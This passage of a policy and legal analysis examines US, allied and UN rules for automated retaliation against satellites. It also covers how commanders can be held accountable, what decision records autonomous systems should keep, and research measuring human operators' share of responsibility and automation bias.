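A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. By the same reasoning, an operator who sends an interceptor against one identified satellite has selected its target. An interceptor set to attack any satellite that comes within 50 kilometres is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has not selected its target.

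The directive permits autonomous weapons but generally requires senior officials to approve them twice. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree before formal development begins. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must agree before the military puts the weapon into service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator for further input. The officials are exercising human judgement about a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone uses it.

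The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the requirement for human judgement. Congress addressed such waivers in the 2026 defence act, and the Institute for Law & AI lists the provision among the act's notable AI measures.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed installations or crewed platforms by intercepting sudden or mass attacks, and that select only objects as targets;
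- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only objects as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, in accordance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons.

These weapons still have to meet the other requirements, including the one on human judgement. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons. It has no exemption for space, and its definition of remotely operated platforms includes those in space.

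### Three automatic responses under the directive

An evasive move, a jammer and an interceptor fall under different parts of these rules.

| Automatic system | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed satellite that dodges by itself | No | No |
| Jammer that selects its own targets | Yes | No, if it qualifies as a non-lethal weapon |
| Interceptor that attacks only what an operator selected | Yes | No |
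| Interceptor that selects its own targets while an operator can stop it | Yes | Yes, unless an exception for defence applies |
| Interceptor that selects its own targets with nobody able to stop it | Yes | Yes |

The evasive move is the simplest case. Directive 3000.09 exempts unarmed platforms, so the owner of an early-warning satellite without weapons may let it dodge without asking anyone. The exemption applies however an opponent might see the manoeuvre, so it would have covered the automatic escape that alarmed the opponent in one of the Sandia paper's stories. The satellite would be harder to call unarmed if its owner used it to ram another one.

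A jammer is a weapon under the directive, which covers non-kinetic as well as kinetic force. If it starts jamming any satellite that behaves in a certain way, it selects its own targets and is autonomous. It may still avoid senior review under the exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force. This exception does not require an operator to supervise the weapon and is not limited to defence, so a jammer programmed to retaliate against one of the attacker's satellites could qualify as easily as one that protects its owner's satellite.

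The exception also does not depend on what the target does. Jamming an early-warning satellite for ten minutes could alarm a nuclear-armed state far more than destroying a minor satellite with an interceptor, yet only the interceptor might need approval from three senior officials. The directive would not apply at all to a cyberattack on a satellite's ground station. Sandia's proposed condition, which depends on how painful a response is, would treat these cases differently.

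The strictest rules apply to automatic interceptors. Suppose one guards an uncrewed satellite and can be stopped by an operator. The exception for crewed platforms does not apply. The exception for remotely piloted or autonomous "vehicles and/or vessels" might, but the directive does not define a vehicle, and the term may have been meant for drones and ships. If a satellite does not count as a vehicle, the interceptor needs both reviews. An interceptor built for retaliation needs both reviews anyway, because the two exceptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

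If Golden Dome became fully autonomous, as Lisa Porter wants, its interceptors would need approval from senior officials, because both exceptions for defence require an operator who can intervene. The officials could approve such a system if they decided that switching it on, and setting its limits beforehand, involved an appropriate level of human judgement.

The directive itself does not require a human in the loop in any of these cases. A semi-autonomous interceptor has an operator who selects its targets, but the Pentagon may build an autonomous one if the responsible officials agree. Without changing the directive, the Pentagon could still use rules of engagement to require a person's approval each time such a weapon is used for retaliation in space, and the public might never learn of the requirement.

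### The overdue revision

The directive's 2023 text was due to be replaced by now. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

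The deadline was 3 September. No revision had appeared in the public record by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. The department could have issued a revision without publishing it.

The memorandum gives some indication of what the new text should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals" through which authority passes. Read strictly, this definition would prevent software from ordering retaliation, though software could still carry out an order a person had given in advance. AI systems must also be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, which is closer to a human on the loop than to a human in the loop.

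One passage makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It does not establish who is accountable for an autonomous weapon's use of force.

The revision might also change which systems the directive covers. Noah Tan, writing in July, saw no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favoured a limited update of the definitions (Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). *Defining Autonomy* goes further and recommends treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could matter for retaliation in space because software that identifies the attacker and recommends a target may shape the decision more than the interceptor does, but the present directive applies only to weapons.

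On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, mainly to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Each service is to set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's stated mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems, and the published plans do not move authority over weapons in orbit away from Space Command.

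### What Congress may add

Congress could put some of these rules into law. On 4 June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would set requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. It defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the directive, so it would not rule out weapons that select their own targets.

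The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of Kelly's bill in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, though most of the text on autonomy follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out the main provisions. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It also gives these phrases some content:

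- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
- The system must give them adequate data for monitoring it.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The department must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The supervision requirement would be stricter than the current directive and could be hard to meet in low orbit, where satellites are often out of contact with the ground. The owner of a jammer there would need relay satellites or would have to design the jammer to stop working whenever it lost contact. The records would meet part of the need for accountability.

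The draft would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Another prohibition covers lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Destroying an uncrewed satellite does not directly kill anyone, so the second prohibition might not apply to it.

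O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) overstate the conflict when they write, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Kelly's measure would effectively override the presidential memorandum by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain. The memorandum does not order the department to remove people, and the Senate draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The draft would prevent a revised directive from dropping the requirements that Congress had written into law.

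The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency. On 14 July a procedural motion to open debate in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). That version orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Congress had not enacted a final bill by early December, so the Senate provisions were still proposals.

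### Other countries and the United Nations

British policy, like American policy, does not always require a human in the loop. The defence ministry's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but a person can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

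France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Its defence ethics committee set out this distinction in 2021. France's 2019 space defence strategy also provides for active defence of French satellites.

China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but its papers for the UN talks define them narrowly, as weapons that operate without human control throughout their mission and that nobody can stop once they have started. An interceptor with a working off switch would fall outside that definition. Russia opposes a new binding treaty, holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and wants each state to decide how to keep control of its weapons.

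The United States and China have also made general commitments to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would extend the principle to conventional weapons and presumably to those in space. But "involve" is a weak word, because an officer who activates an automatic jammer is involved in whatever it does hours later.

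Two sets of UN talks deal with parts of the problem. In one, governments meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their mandate is to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. An interceptor that selected its own targets might count as one even if it attacked only uncrewed satellites, but a jammer would be difficult to include. The group works by consensus, so Russia or any other participant can effectively block a decision.

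In the talks on space, Russia and China have long proposed a treaty against placing weapons there, while the United Kingdom, France and other Western states have preferred norms of responsible behaviour, such as not testing destructive anti-satellite missiles. A UN working group due to run until 2028 now covers both approaches. Neither approach determines whether a person must approve a response to an attack on a satellite.

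## What the responsible person answers for, and how it can be checked

Even if a commander has the authority to order retaliation and a directive requires human judgement, nobody may have to account for the result. Accountability needs a named person, a standard, a record, and a body that can judge the record against the standard.

Three of these parts do not require anyone to be at the controls when a weapon fires. Governments and courts develop the standard beforehand, a computer can keep the record, and an inquiry, a parliamentary committee or a court judges afterwards. The dispute is about the named person. Armed forces have long held commanders to account for orders that others carried out hours later, so absence alone does not excuse a commander. But the longer the gap between an order and its effect, the more the facts can change, and whether the use of force is lawful depends heavily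 on the facts.

State responsibility cannot replace personal responsibility. Katariina Simonen of Finland's National Defence University notes in the Journal of Autonomy and Security Studies (2026) that, under the Outer Space Treaty, a government answers for what private bodies do in space as if it had acted itself. It would certainly have to answer for its own automatic satellites. But it could apologise and pay for the damage without any official explaining why a satellite had attacked.

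### When a state may respond with force

The UN Charter applies in space as on Earth. It forbids states from using force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Charter does not define "armed attack", but in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects.

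O'Meara (2025) writes in *Self-defence in outer space* that attacks causing no physical damage, such as jamming and limited cyberattacks, are especially hard to classify. Lawyers disagree about whether jamming can be a use of force, and the Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* treats the question as open. Pobjie and Azcárate Ortega (2024), in *Space Security Legal Primer 1*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, find it uncertain how the ban on force applies to space in general.

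The United States sets a lower threshold for an armed attack than the court does. In *Conflict on the Final Frontier*, the US Air Force lawyer Ross Brown writes that the United States considers no unlawful use of force too minor to count as an armed attack. An American officer could therefore claim self-defence in a case where most foreign lawyers would reject the claim.

After an armed attack, the victim state may use force only if doing so is necessary and proportionate. In O'Meara's account, necessity requires that peaceful means be unavailable or unlikely to work, that the target be military and have some connection with the attack, and that the victim have a reasonable and objective basis for identifying the attacker. If the victim strikes the wrong state, its intended defence may itself be an armed attack, and that state could lawfully respond with force.

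Proportionality limits the whole response to what the victim needs to halt, repel or prevent the attack. Harm to civilians and other states also counts, and in orbit it can last for years. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007. O'Meara reports that fragments struck a small Russian satellite six years later and knocked it out of its orbit. In a shorter article for Just Security, O'Meara concludes that reversible means are the most likely to be proportionate and that a state defending itself should generally choose targets on Earth.

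The number of satellites destroyed is a poor measure of harm. Michael Simpson, then of the Secure World Foundation, pointed out that losing one satellite may be devastating for a country that depends on it, while a major space power can work around the loss (Stevenson 2018, *Principles of Response to Aggression in Space*).

In O'Meara's view, the tests of necessity and proportionality still apply once a war has begun. The 2024 Woomera Manual, which sets out 48 rules on military activities in space, covers them only briefly, and O'Meara worries that its structure could lead readers to think they stop applying. The law of armed conflict applies separately and forbids direct attacks on civilian satellites, whichever side started the war.

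### Why punishment is not self-defence

Governments use "retaliation" for actions that differ greatly in law. A state may be acting in self-defence if it uses force to stop an attack or prevent the next one. Using force only to punish an attack that is over is an armed reprisal, which most lawyers consider illegal. O'Meara warns that striking a satellite with no functional link to the attack risks being "punitive and unlawful".

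Some governments do not accept these limits. Simonen notes that some states have claimed a right to armed reprisals against small-scale uses of force. In 2022 Russia warned that commercial satellites serving military purposes could become legitimate targets for retaliation. O'Meara calls this view deeply problematic, because a target must be connected with the attack as well as have a military use.

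The law therefore limits deterrence by punishment. A state can lawfully threaten to use force in response to an attack on its satellites only if that force would be defensive when used. Nancy Gallagher of the University of Maryland, another of the experts in Stevenson's survey, advised governments to decide first whether they want to condemn an attack, punish it or reverse the attacker's gains. Somebody has to make that choice before anyone can judge whether a particular strike was lawful.

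States also have options that do not involve force. They may always do things that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats. They may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state but that a victim may use to make that state end its own wrongdoing and repair the harm. Jamming a satellite in return could be one, since telecommunications rules normally forbid harmful interference. Brown sets out the conditions:

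- The other state must already have committed a wrongful act. A state may not take countermeasures against an attack that it merely expects.
- The victim must demand reparation, give notice and offer to negotiate. It may act first if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
- The effects must be reversible as far as possible.
- The harm must be proportionate to the injury that the victim suffered.
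- The victim must stop once the other state has ended its wrongdoing and made reparation. It must also stop if the wrongdoing has ended and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions.
- On the majority view, the victim may not use force.

Proportionality means something different for countermeasures than for self-defence. A state defending itself may do what is needed to stop the attack, even if this harms the attacker more than the attack harmed the victim. A countermeasure has to match the injury it responds to. If the only way to end some minor jamming is to wreck an expensive jammer, the law of countermeasures probably forbids it.

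Brown considers this unrealistic and expects governments under pressure to exaggerate interference into an "armed attack" so that they can respond. Brown proposes a new legal category, "defensive counteractions", that would let a victim use force only against the interfering device and without creating debris. It would cover only ongoing interference, so it would not permit retaliation for an attack that had ended.

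### A jammed satellite and a destroyed one

Suppose Country A jams one of Country B's military communications satellites for an hour. In a second case, A destroys the satellite with a missile. The table applies the majority view of the law to both cases.

| Question | Jammed for an hour | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an armed attack? | Doubtful | Probably, depending on its scale and effects |
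| May B use force? | Probably not | Yes, if B needs force to stop or prevent further attacks |
| May B use force only to punish A? | No | No |
| May B take countermeasures without force? | Yes, within the limits above, while A still owes reparation | Yes, within the limits above, while A still owes reparation |

Past practice supports a cautious reading of the first case. Simonen observes that states have jammed satellites without provoking a military response based on self-defence. But the example given is Russia's jamming of satellite navigation in Ukraine, where a war was already under way, so it is weak evidence of how a state would react in peacetime.

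It is doubtful whether jamming counts as force. If it does not, A has not committed an armed attack by jamming B, but B can jam one of A's satellites as a countermeasure without breaking the ban on force. B would still have to compare the harm it would cause with the harm it suffered. If B lost an hour of routine communications, depriving A of missile warning for an hour would be far more dangerous, even though it lasted no longer.

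In the second case, the satellite stays destroyed and A continues to owe reparation, so B has plenty of time for countermeasures. B can justify force only if it has reason to expect another attack. It might be acting in self-defence if it destroyed the launcher being readied to fire a second missile, but not if it destroyed an unrelated satellite a month later to match its own loss.

Software can check some of the legal conditions. It can detect whether the jamming has stopped, limit B's own jamming to an hour and select a reversible weapon over an irreversible one. It can also apply a rule about how long a pause must last before renewed jamming counts as a new wrongful act, but a person has to choose that length because the law doesn't specify one. Brown treats six months of jamming that pauses for five minutes after every 24 hours as a single act, while two separate days of jamming six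 months apart would almost certainly be two.

Other conditions require B to judge whether A intends to attack again, whether diplomacy could still work and who else relies on the satellite that B wants to jam. A government can think about some of this before a crisis and may record its conclusions in an advance authorisation. But the most important judgements about retaliation come after the attack, because a government cannot establish in advance who carried it out or whether the attacker has finished.

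### The moral case and the commander's duty

None of these rules expressly requires a human to make the judgements. One argument that a person should do so comes from the philosophy of free will. To be morally responsible for an action, an agent needs guidance control, which Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes as the ability to reason about the action beforehand, to change course for ethical reasons and to decide by one's own reasoning. An officer who considers destroying a satellite but holds back because a neighbouring country depends on it has guidance control.

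Critics of autonomous weapons add that machines cannot reason about necessity and proportionality as the law requires, and cannot adapt when morally important facts change. Devitt, who takes no side on whether to allow such weapons, replies that machines may come to reason through these matters faster and more thoroughly than people. This reply has become stronger as AI has improved, so objections based on what machines cannot do may be temporary. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, for example, cites published software that works under explicit legal constraints and returns a set of permissible options.

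A further objection is that even a machine with excellent judgement cannot be disciplined and does not suffer if it loses its command. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it was wrong to use a sufficiently autonomous weapon because neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly take the blame for what it did. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Sparrow was writing about weapons that kill people, and his argument carries less weight when a satellite moves out of the way or briefly jams a signal than when its response might start a war.

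Military law gives a more practical reason to keep a commander involved. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent and report breaches by their subordinates. The articles also hold responsible any superiors who had reason to know of a breach and did not do what they could to stop it. Commanders can hardly meet these duties if they do not understand what their forces are about to do.

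An article on The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, applies the doctrine to a commander who receives a machine's recommendation to strike a target on land. In its hypothetical case, an ally built the model, the screen shows a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide. The commander has not reviewed the software and cannot fully audit it, yet answers for the strike. Having an identifiable person present provides one part of accountability, but the article finds no settled standard in published Australian doctrine for judging that person's decision.

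Command responsibility also fits retaliation in space imperfectly. It concerns breaches of the law of armed conflict by people under a commander's control, and a satellite cannot commit a war crime or be punished for one. The doctrine does not cover the decision to use force either. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, only people in a position to control or direct their state's political or military action can be guilty of aggression, which would exclude an operator at a console. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court, so they would probably have to hold their own people to account.

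### Whether the people behind the machine can answer for it

Defenders of autonomy reply that people remain responsible when a machine acts, because people designed, certified and switched on the system. Jesús Bernal Allende, a consultant who has written a book on law for autonomous systems in space, makes this argument in an interview with Constellations, which is published by the satellite technology company Kratos. He says each person involved should answer for what they controlled and knew. He adds that operators who deploy a system with authority to act cannot disown the consequences, and that they are liable if it acts outside its certified limits, even if the action turns out well.

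Bernal Allende says in the interview that the idea of a human in the loop no longer holds when signals take more than 24 minutes to reach a spacecraft. Delays that long occur between planets, so this premise does not apply to satellites around the Earth. The rest of the argument does not depend on such delays.

The argument works well for harm that somebody should have foreseen. Suppose a commander authorises a satellite to jam one of Country A's relay satellites for ten minutes whenever A jams an early-warning satellite. The system works as designed, but that morning a third country has moved its maritime distress calls onto the relay because its own satellite failed, and the jamming blocks a call from a sinking ship. The commander did not expect this, but satellites do change users, and an inquiry could reasonably ask why the order did not require a check on who was using the relay. The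 commander or the designers would have to answer for the omission.

Now suppose that the satellite uses a learned model to choose its target. In a situation unlike any in its tests, it jams a different relay, for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. The designers met every requirement and the commander followed every procedure. They can answer for deciding to accept the risk of a surprise, but they cannot explain why the satellite chose this relay, because none of them chose it. Bernal Allende's rule would make the operator liable if the choice fell outside the certified limits, but it would not explain the choice.

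Taking such a risk may sometimes be acceptable. Devitt compares a weapon to an arrow, over which the archer has less control the longer it is in the air. If a careful archer shoots an arrow and something unforeseeable happens before it lands, people have usually regarded the harm as terrible luck rather than wrongdoing. An order to a satellite can stay in force for weeks, so by this comparison the person who gave it may have much less control than the archer.

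How much a machine's unpredictability matters depends on whether the commander had an alternative to relying on it. A satellite with ten seconds to escape will be lost unless it acts on standing orders, so its owner has a good reason to accept some unpredictability. Once an attack is over, the commander can usually reassess the situation before responding. If a machine then retaliates against the wrong satellite, the commander has to explain why nobody checked first. A person who checked might still have missed the mistake, and how much human approval helps is a separate empirical question.

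### What a useful record contains

Every version of this argument depends on knowing what the machine did and why. The Space Review's article on authority in orbit proposes a "deferred accountability" network for satellites that have lost contact with the ground. Each satellite would log every decision it made on its own, in a form that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the chain of command would audit the log once contact returned. A common way to protect a log is to store in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that any later change causes a mismatch.

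Such protection shows only that nobody has edited the log. If a sensor misidentified debris as a weapon, the log will still contain that error. An attack that destroys the satellite may also destroy the log, unless the satellite can first copy it to other satellites.

*Decisions without deciders* deals with the content of the record. Ordinary logs show what happened but seldom what the system considered and rejected. The article calls for three records:

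- **The observed state and the system's confidence in it.** A reviewer can then distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information.
- **The available options and their scores.** If a satellite destroyed its target, the reviewer can see whether it also considered jamming and how it compared the two.
- **The version of the model in use.** Engineers retrain models and adjust thresholds, so a test on today's version may not reproduce last month's decision.

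The system has to make these records when it acts. A second model could produce an explanation later, but the article warns that the explanation would be plausible rather than true. The Cove suggests a similar record for strikes on land, with a warning if the training data came from an unknown source or an ally.

The Pentagon could get such records by requiring them in its requests for proposals, giving bidders credit for meeting the requirement and having them demonstrate compliance before delivery. The article also proposes a named authority who can order or override the system's decisions in an emergency and who answers for them. It is mainly about software that allocates bandwidth and satellite images in a crisis, not about weapons, but the records would suit a retaliatory weapon at least as well. They resemble those that the Senate's draft defence bill would require.

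The article wrongly says that European record-keeping duties for high-risk AI took full effect on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amendment postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. It could still be a model for military rules, but civil practice is not as far ahead as the article suggests.

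A reviewer with a complete record still needs a test to apply. Bernal Allende argues that the reviewer should ask whether the decision was within the best range the design permitted, given the information, limits and objectives the system had, rather than whether a human would have made the same decision. Information that emerged later would not count against the decision. This test is fair to the people who relied on the system, and it could expose a malfunction quickly.

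The test is too narrow to be the only standard. The satellite that silenced the distress calls would pass, because it did what its design allowed. A reviewer would also have to ask whether the design and the order were lawful and sensible, which means applying the law of self-defence and countermeasures to the people who approved them.

### The limits of review after the event

Reviewing a log afterwards cannot undo an escalation. A satellite in low orbit might jam an opponent's early-warning satellite while out of contact and report it an hour later. By then the opponent may have put its nuclear forces on alert or fired back. The record could still help the government explain a mistake, if the opponent believed it, and the prospect of an audit might make designers and commanders more careful, but nobody would have a chance to stop the action. Deferred review is therefore reasonable for an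 evasive manoeuvre, which harms nobody unless it causes a collision, but it is a poor arrangement for destroying a satellite, particularly since retaliation can usually wait until contact returns.

Secrecy also limits what a review can achieve. Investigators inside the chain of command could see the whole record but might be judging their own superiors, while more independent outsiders would see much less. The dispute over Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to help identify targets, shows how secrecy can leave facts unsettled. Journalists reported that officers approved its recommendations very quickly, the Israeli military called the reported figures baseless, and The Cove notes that the specifics remain in dispute.

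Bernal Allende proposes that operators register how their autonomous systems behave, so that others can consult the register before approaching them. This could prevent accidents involving civilian satellites. But if a military published the exact conditions under which its satellite retaliates, an enemy would learn how to stay just below them, or how to trigger retaliation against somebody else. A legislative committee or a panel of inspectors with security clearance could make the review more independent by examining the records in private.

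A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council, and O'Meara argues that such reports need enough information for third parties to judge whether the state identified the right attacker. This may be fairly easy if the attack was a missile launched from the ground. If it was a laser, a jammer or a cyberattack, the evidence might reveal how the victim monitors its enemies. A state that withholds the evidence for that reason may be unable to show that it acted lawfully, even if it did.

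## Whether a person in the loop really decides

An inquiry can ask an officer to explain a decision only if the officer really made it. A person may approve every action a weapon takes and still contribute little to the decision, because the machine supplies the picture of events, the options and the deadline. This was true of the operator in the earlier example, who had twenty seconds to act and a single response on the screen.

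The US government acknowledged in a statement to the UN talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who approves strikes by "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

### Measuring the person's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure how much a person working with an automated system contributes to the outcome. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties the person must answer for. They measure causal responsibility as the share of the outcome's uncertainty that the automation does not explain. The operator's share would be zero if an observer who knew everything the machine had measured and recommended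 could always predict whether the weapon would fire, and 100 per cent if that knowledge did not help the observer predict it at all.

For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) ÷ H(Z) = H(X/Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

Y is the machine's classification, X is the operator's choice and Z is whether the weapon fires. Z always matches X because the operator makes the final decision. H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of choice x. The slash means "given", so H(X/Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice once the machine's classification is known.

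In a simplified case, the machine recommends firing half the time and holding half the time, and the operator is equally likely to reject either recommendation. Firing and holding are then equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit and the share equals H(X/Y). If the operator rejects 20 per cent of the recommendations, the share is −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72.

| How often the operator departs from the advice | Operator's share |
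|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Never | 0 |

A high share does not prove good judgement, since the operator in the top row could be tossing a coin. Random disagreement is especially dangerous when the machine seldom recommends firing. If it recommends firing in one case out of 100, and a careless operator departs from its advice at random 1 per cent of the time, half of all shots will go against the machine's advice. The operator's share will be about 58 per cent.

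A low share does not prove negligence either. An operator who checks each recommendation against good independent evidence and finds the machine right every time scores zero, as does one who never checks. The measure is also an average over many decisions, although *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach to past events. No state has a long enough record of retaliation in space to estimate the probabilities, so they would have to come from exercises.

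The model is more useful for comparing designs. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. But the share rises if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how serious mistakes are. An operator who worries much more about a wrongful strike than the designers do may have a share of 40 to 50 per cent, even when the machine is three times as good.

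They also find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, since both may receive the same information and have the same power to decide. However, the model does not account for time. If the operator reacts too slowly, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will.

### The share people take in practice

The model assumes a perfectly rational operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how real people behave by giving 60 students a simulated factory job. Each student saw rectangles of varying height and decided whether each one represented an intact or a defective item. The heights of the two groups overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed how an automatic classifier had labeled the item.

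Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Every student did 100 trials with a classifier that was right 69 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 trials with each were mainly for learning.

| Student's own ability | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69 per cent | 77 per cent |
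| Low | Better | 12 per cent | 46 per cent |
| High | Weaker | 87 per cent | 85 per cent |
| High | Better | 47 per cent | 60 per cent |

The predictions were fairly accurate except in the second row, where students with the hard task and the better classifier intervened far more than they should have. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the light. A second experiment repeated this condition with 30 other students and measured a share of 43 per cent.

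The students also rated their own contribution in a questionnaire. These ratings closely followed the measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the averages for the six conditions in the two experiments. The students' contribution was therefore close to what they felt it was, and further from what a rational person would have contributed. Their sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had changed the result. They were mostly engineering students, and they learned at once whether each answer was right, which an officer deciding on retaliation would not.

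Other people may judge an operator's responsibility quite differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli dairy where a faulty sensor sometimes reports that a full milk tank is empty. An operator who trusts a false report will flush the tank with detergent and ruin the milk. Reports that a tank is empty are right 99.975 per cent of the time, and climbing up to check delays production, so the best policy is always to obey them. The model therefore gives the operator a zero share of the responsibility.

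The researchers told five people at the dairy about an incident that destroyed about 2,000 litres of milk, then asked them who was responsible. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor and two managers held that operator fully responsible, and a production worker took a similar view. Five people are too few to show a general pattern, but a military inquiry could make the same mistake by blaming an officer for trusting a system they had good reason to trust.

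The best policy in the dairy depends on how much worse a mistake is than a delay, and that ratio would be very different for retaliation. In the dairy, ruining a tank costs about seven times as much as an unnecessary check. In retaliation, with an equally reliable alert, checking every time would be worthwhile if a mistake did more than about 4,000 times as much harm as the delay. The harm from destroying the wrong state's satellite could easily exceed that threshold.

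### Advice under time pressure

People who work with automated advice tend either to rely on it too much (automation bias) or to reject it even when it is good (algorithm aversion). The most relevant recent experiment tested future army officers for both.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. In May 2025 the cadets had to decide within 10 or 7 seconds whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After their first answer, they usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. The study compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

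In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but hearing this made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs.

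Both groups appeared to reject correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The researchers say they looked at cases where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they count 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if they had included every easier trial with AI advice. If they did include all of those trials, many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

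The cadets in the experiment could see the aircraft for themselves and committed to an answer before receiving the machine's advice. Both conditions made it easier to resist bad advice than it might be in an operations centre. An officer whose screen already labels a satellite hostile has neither advantage.

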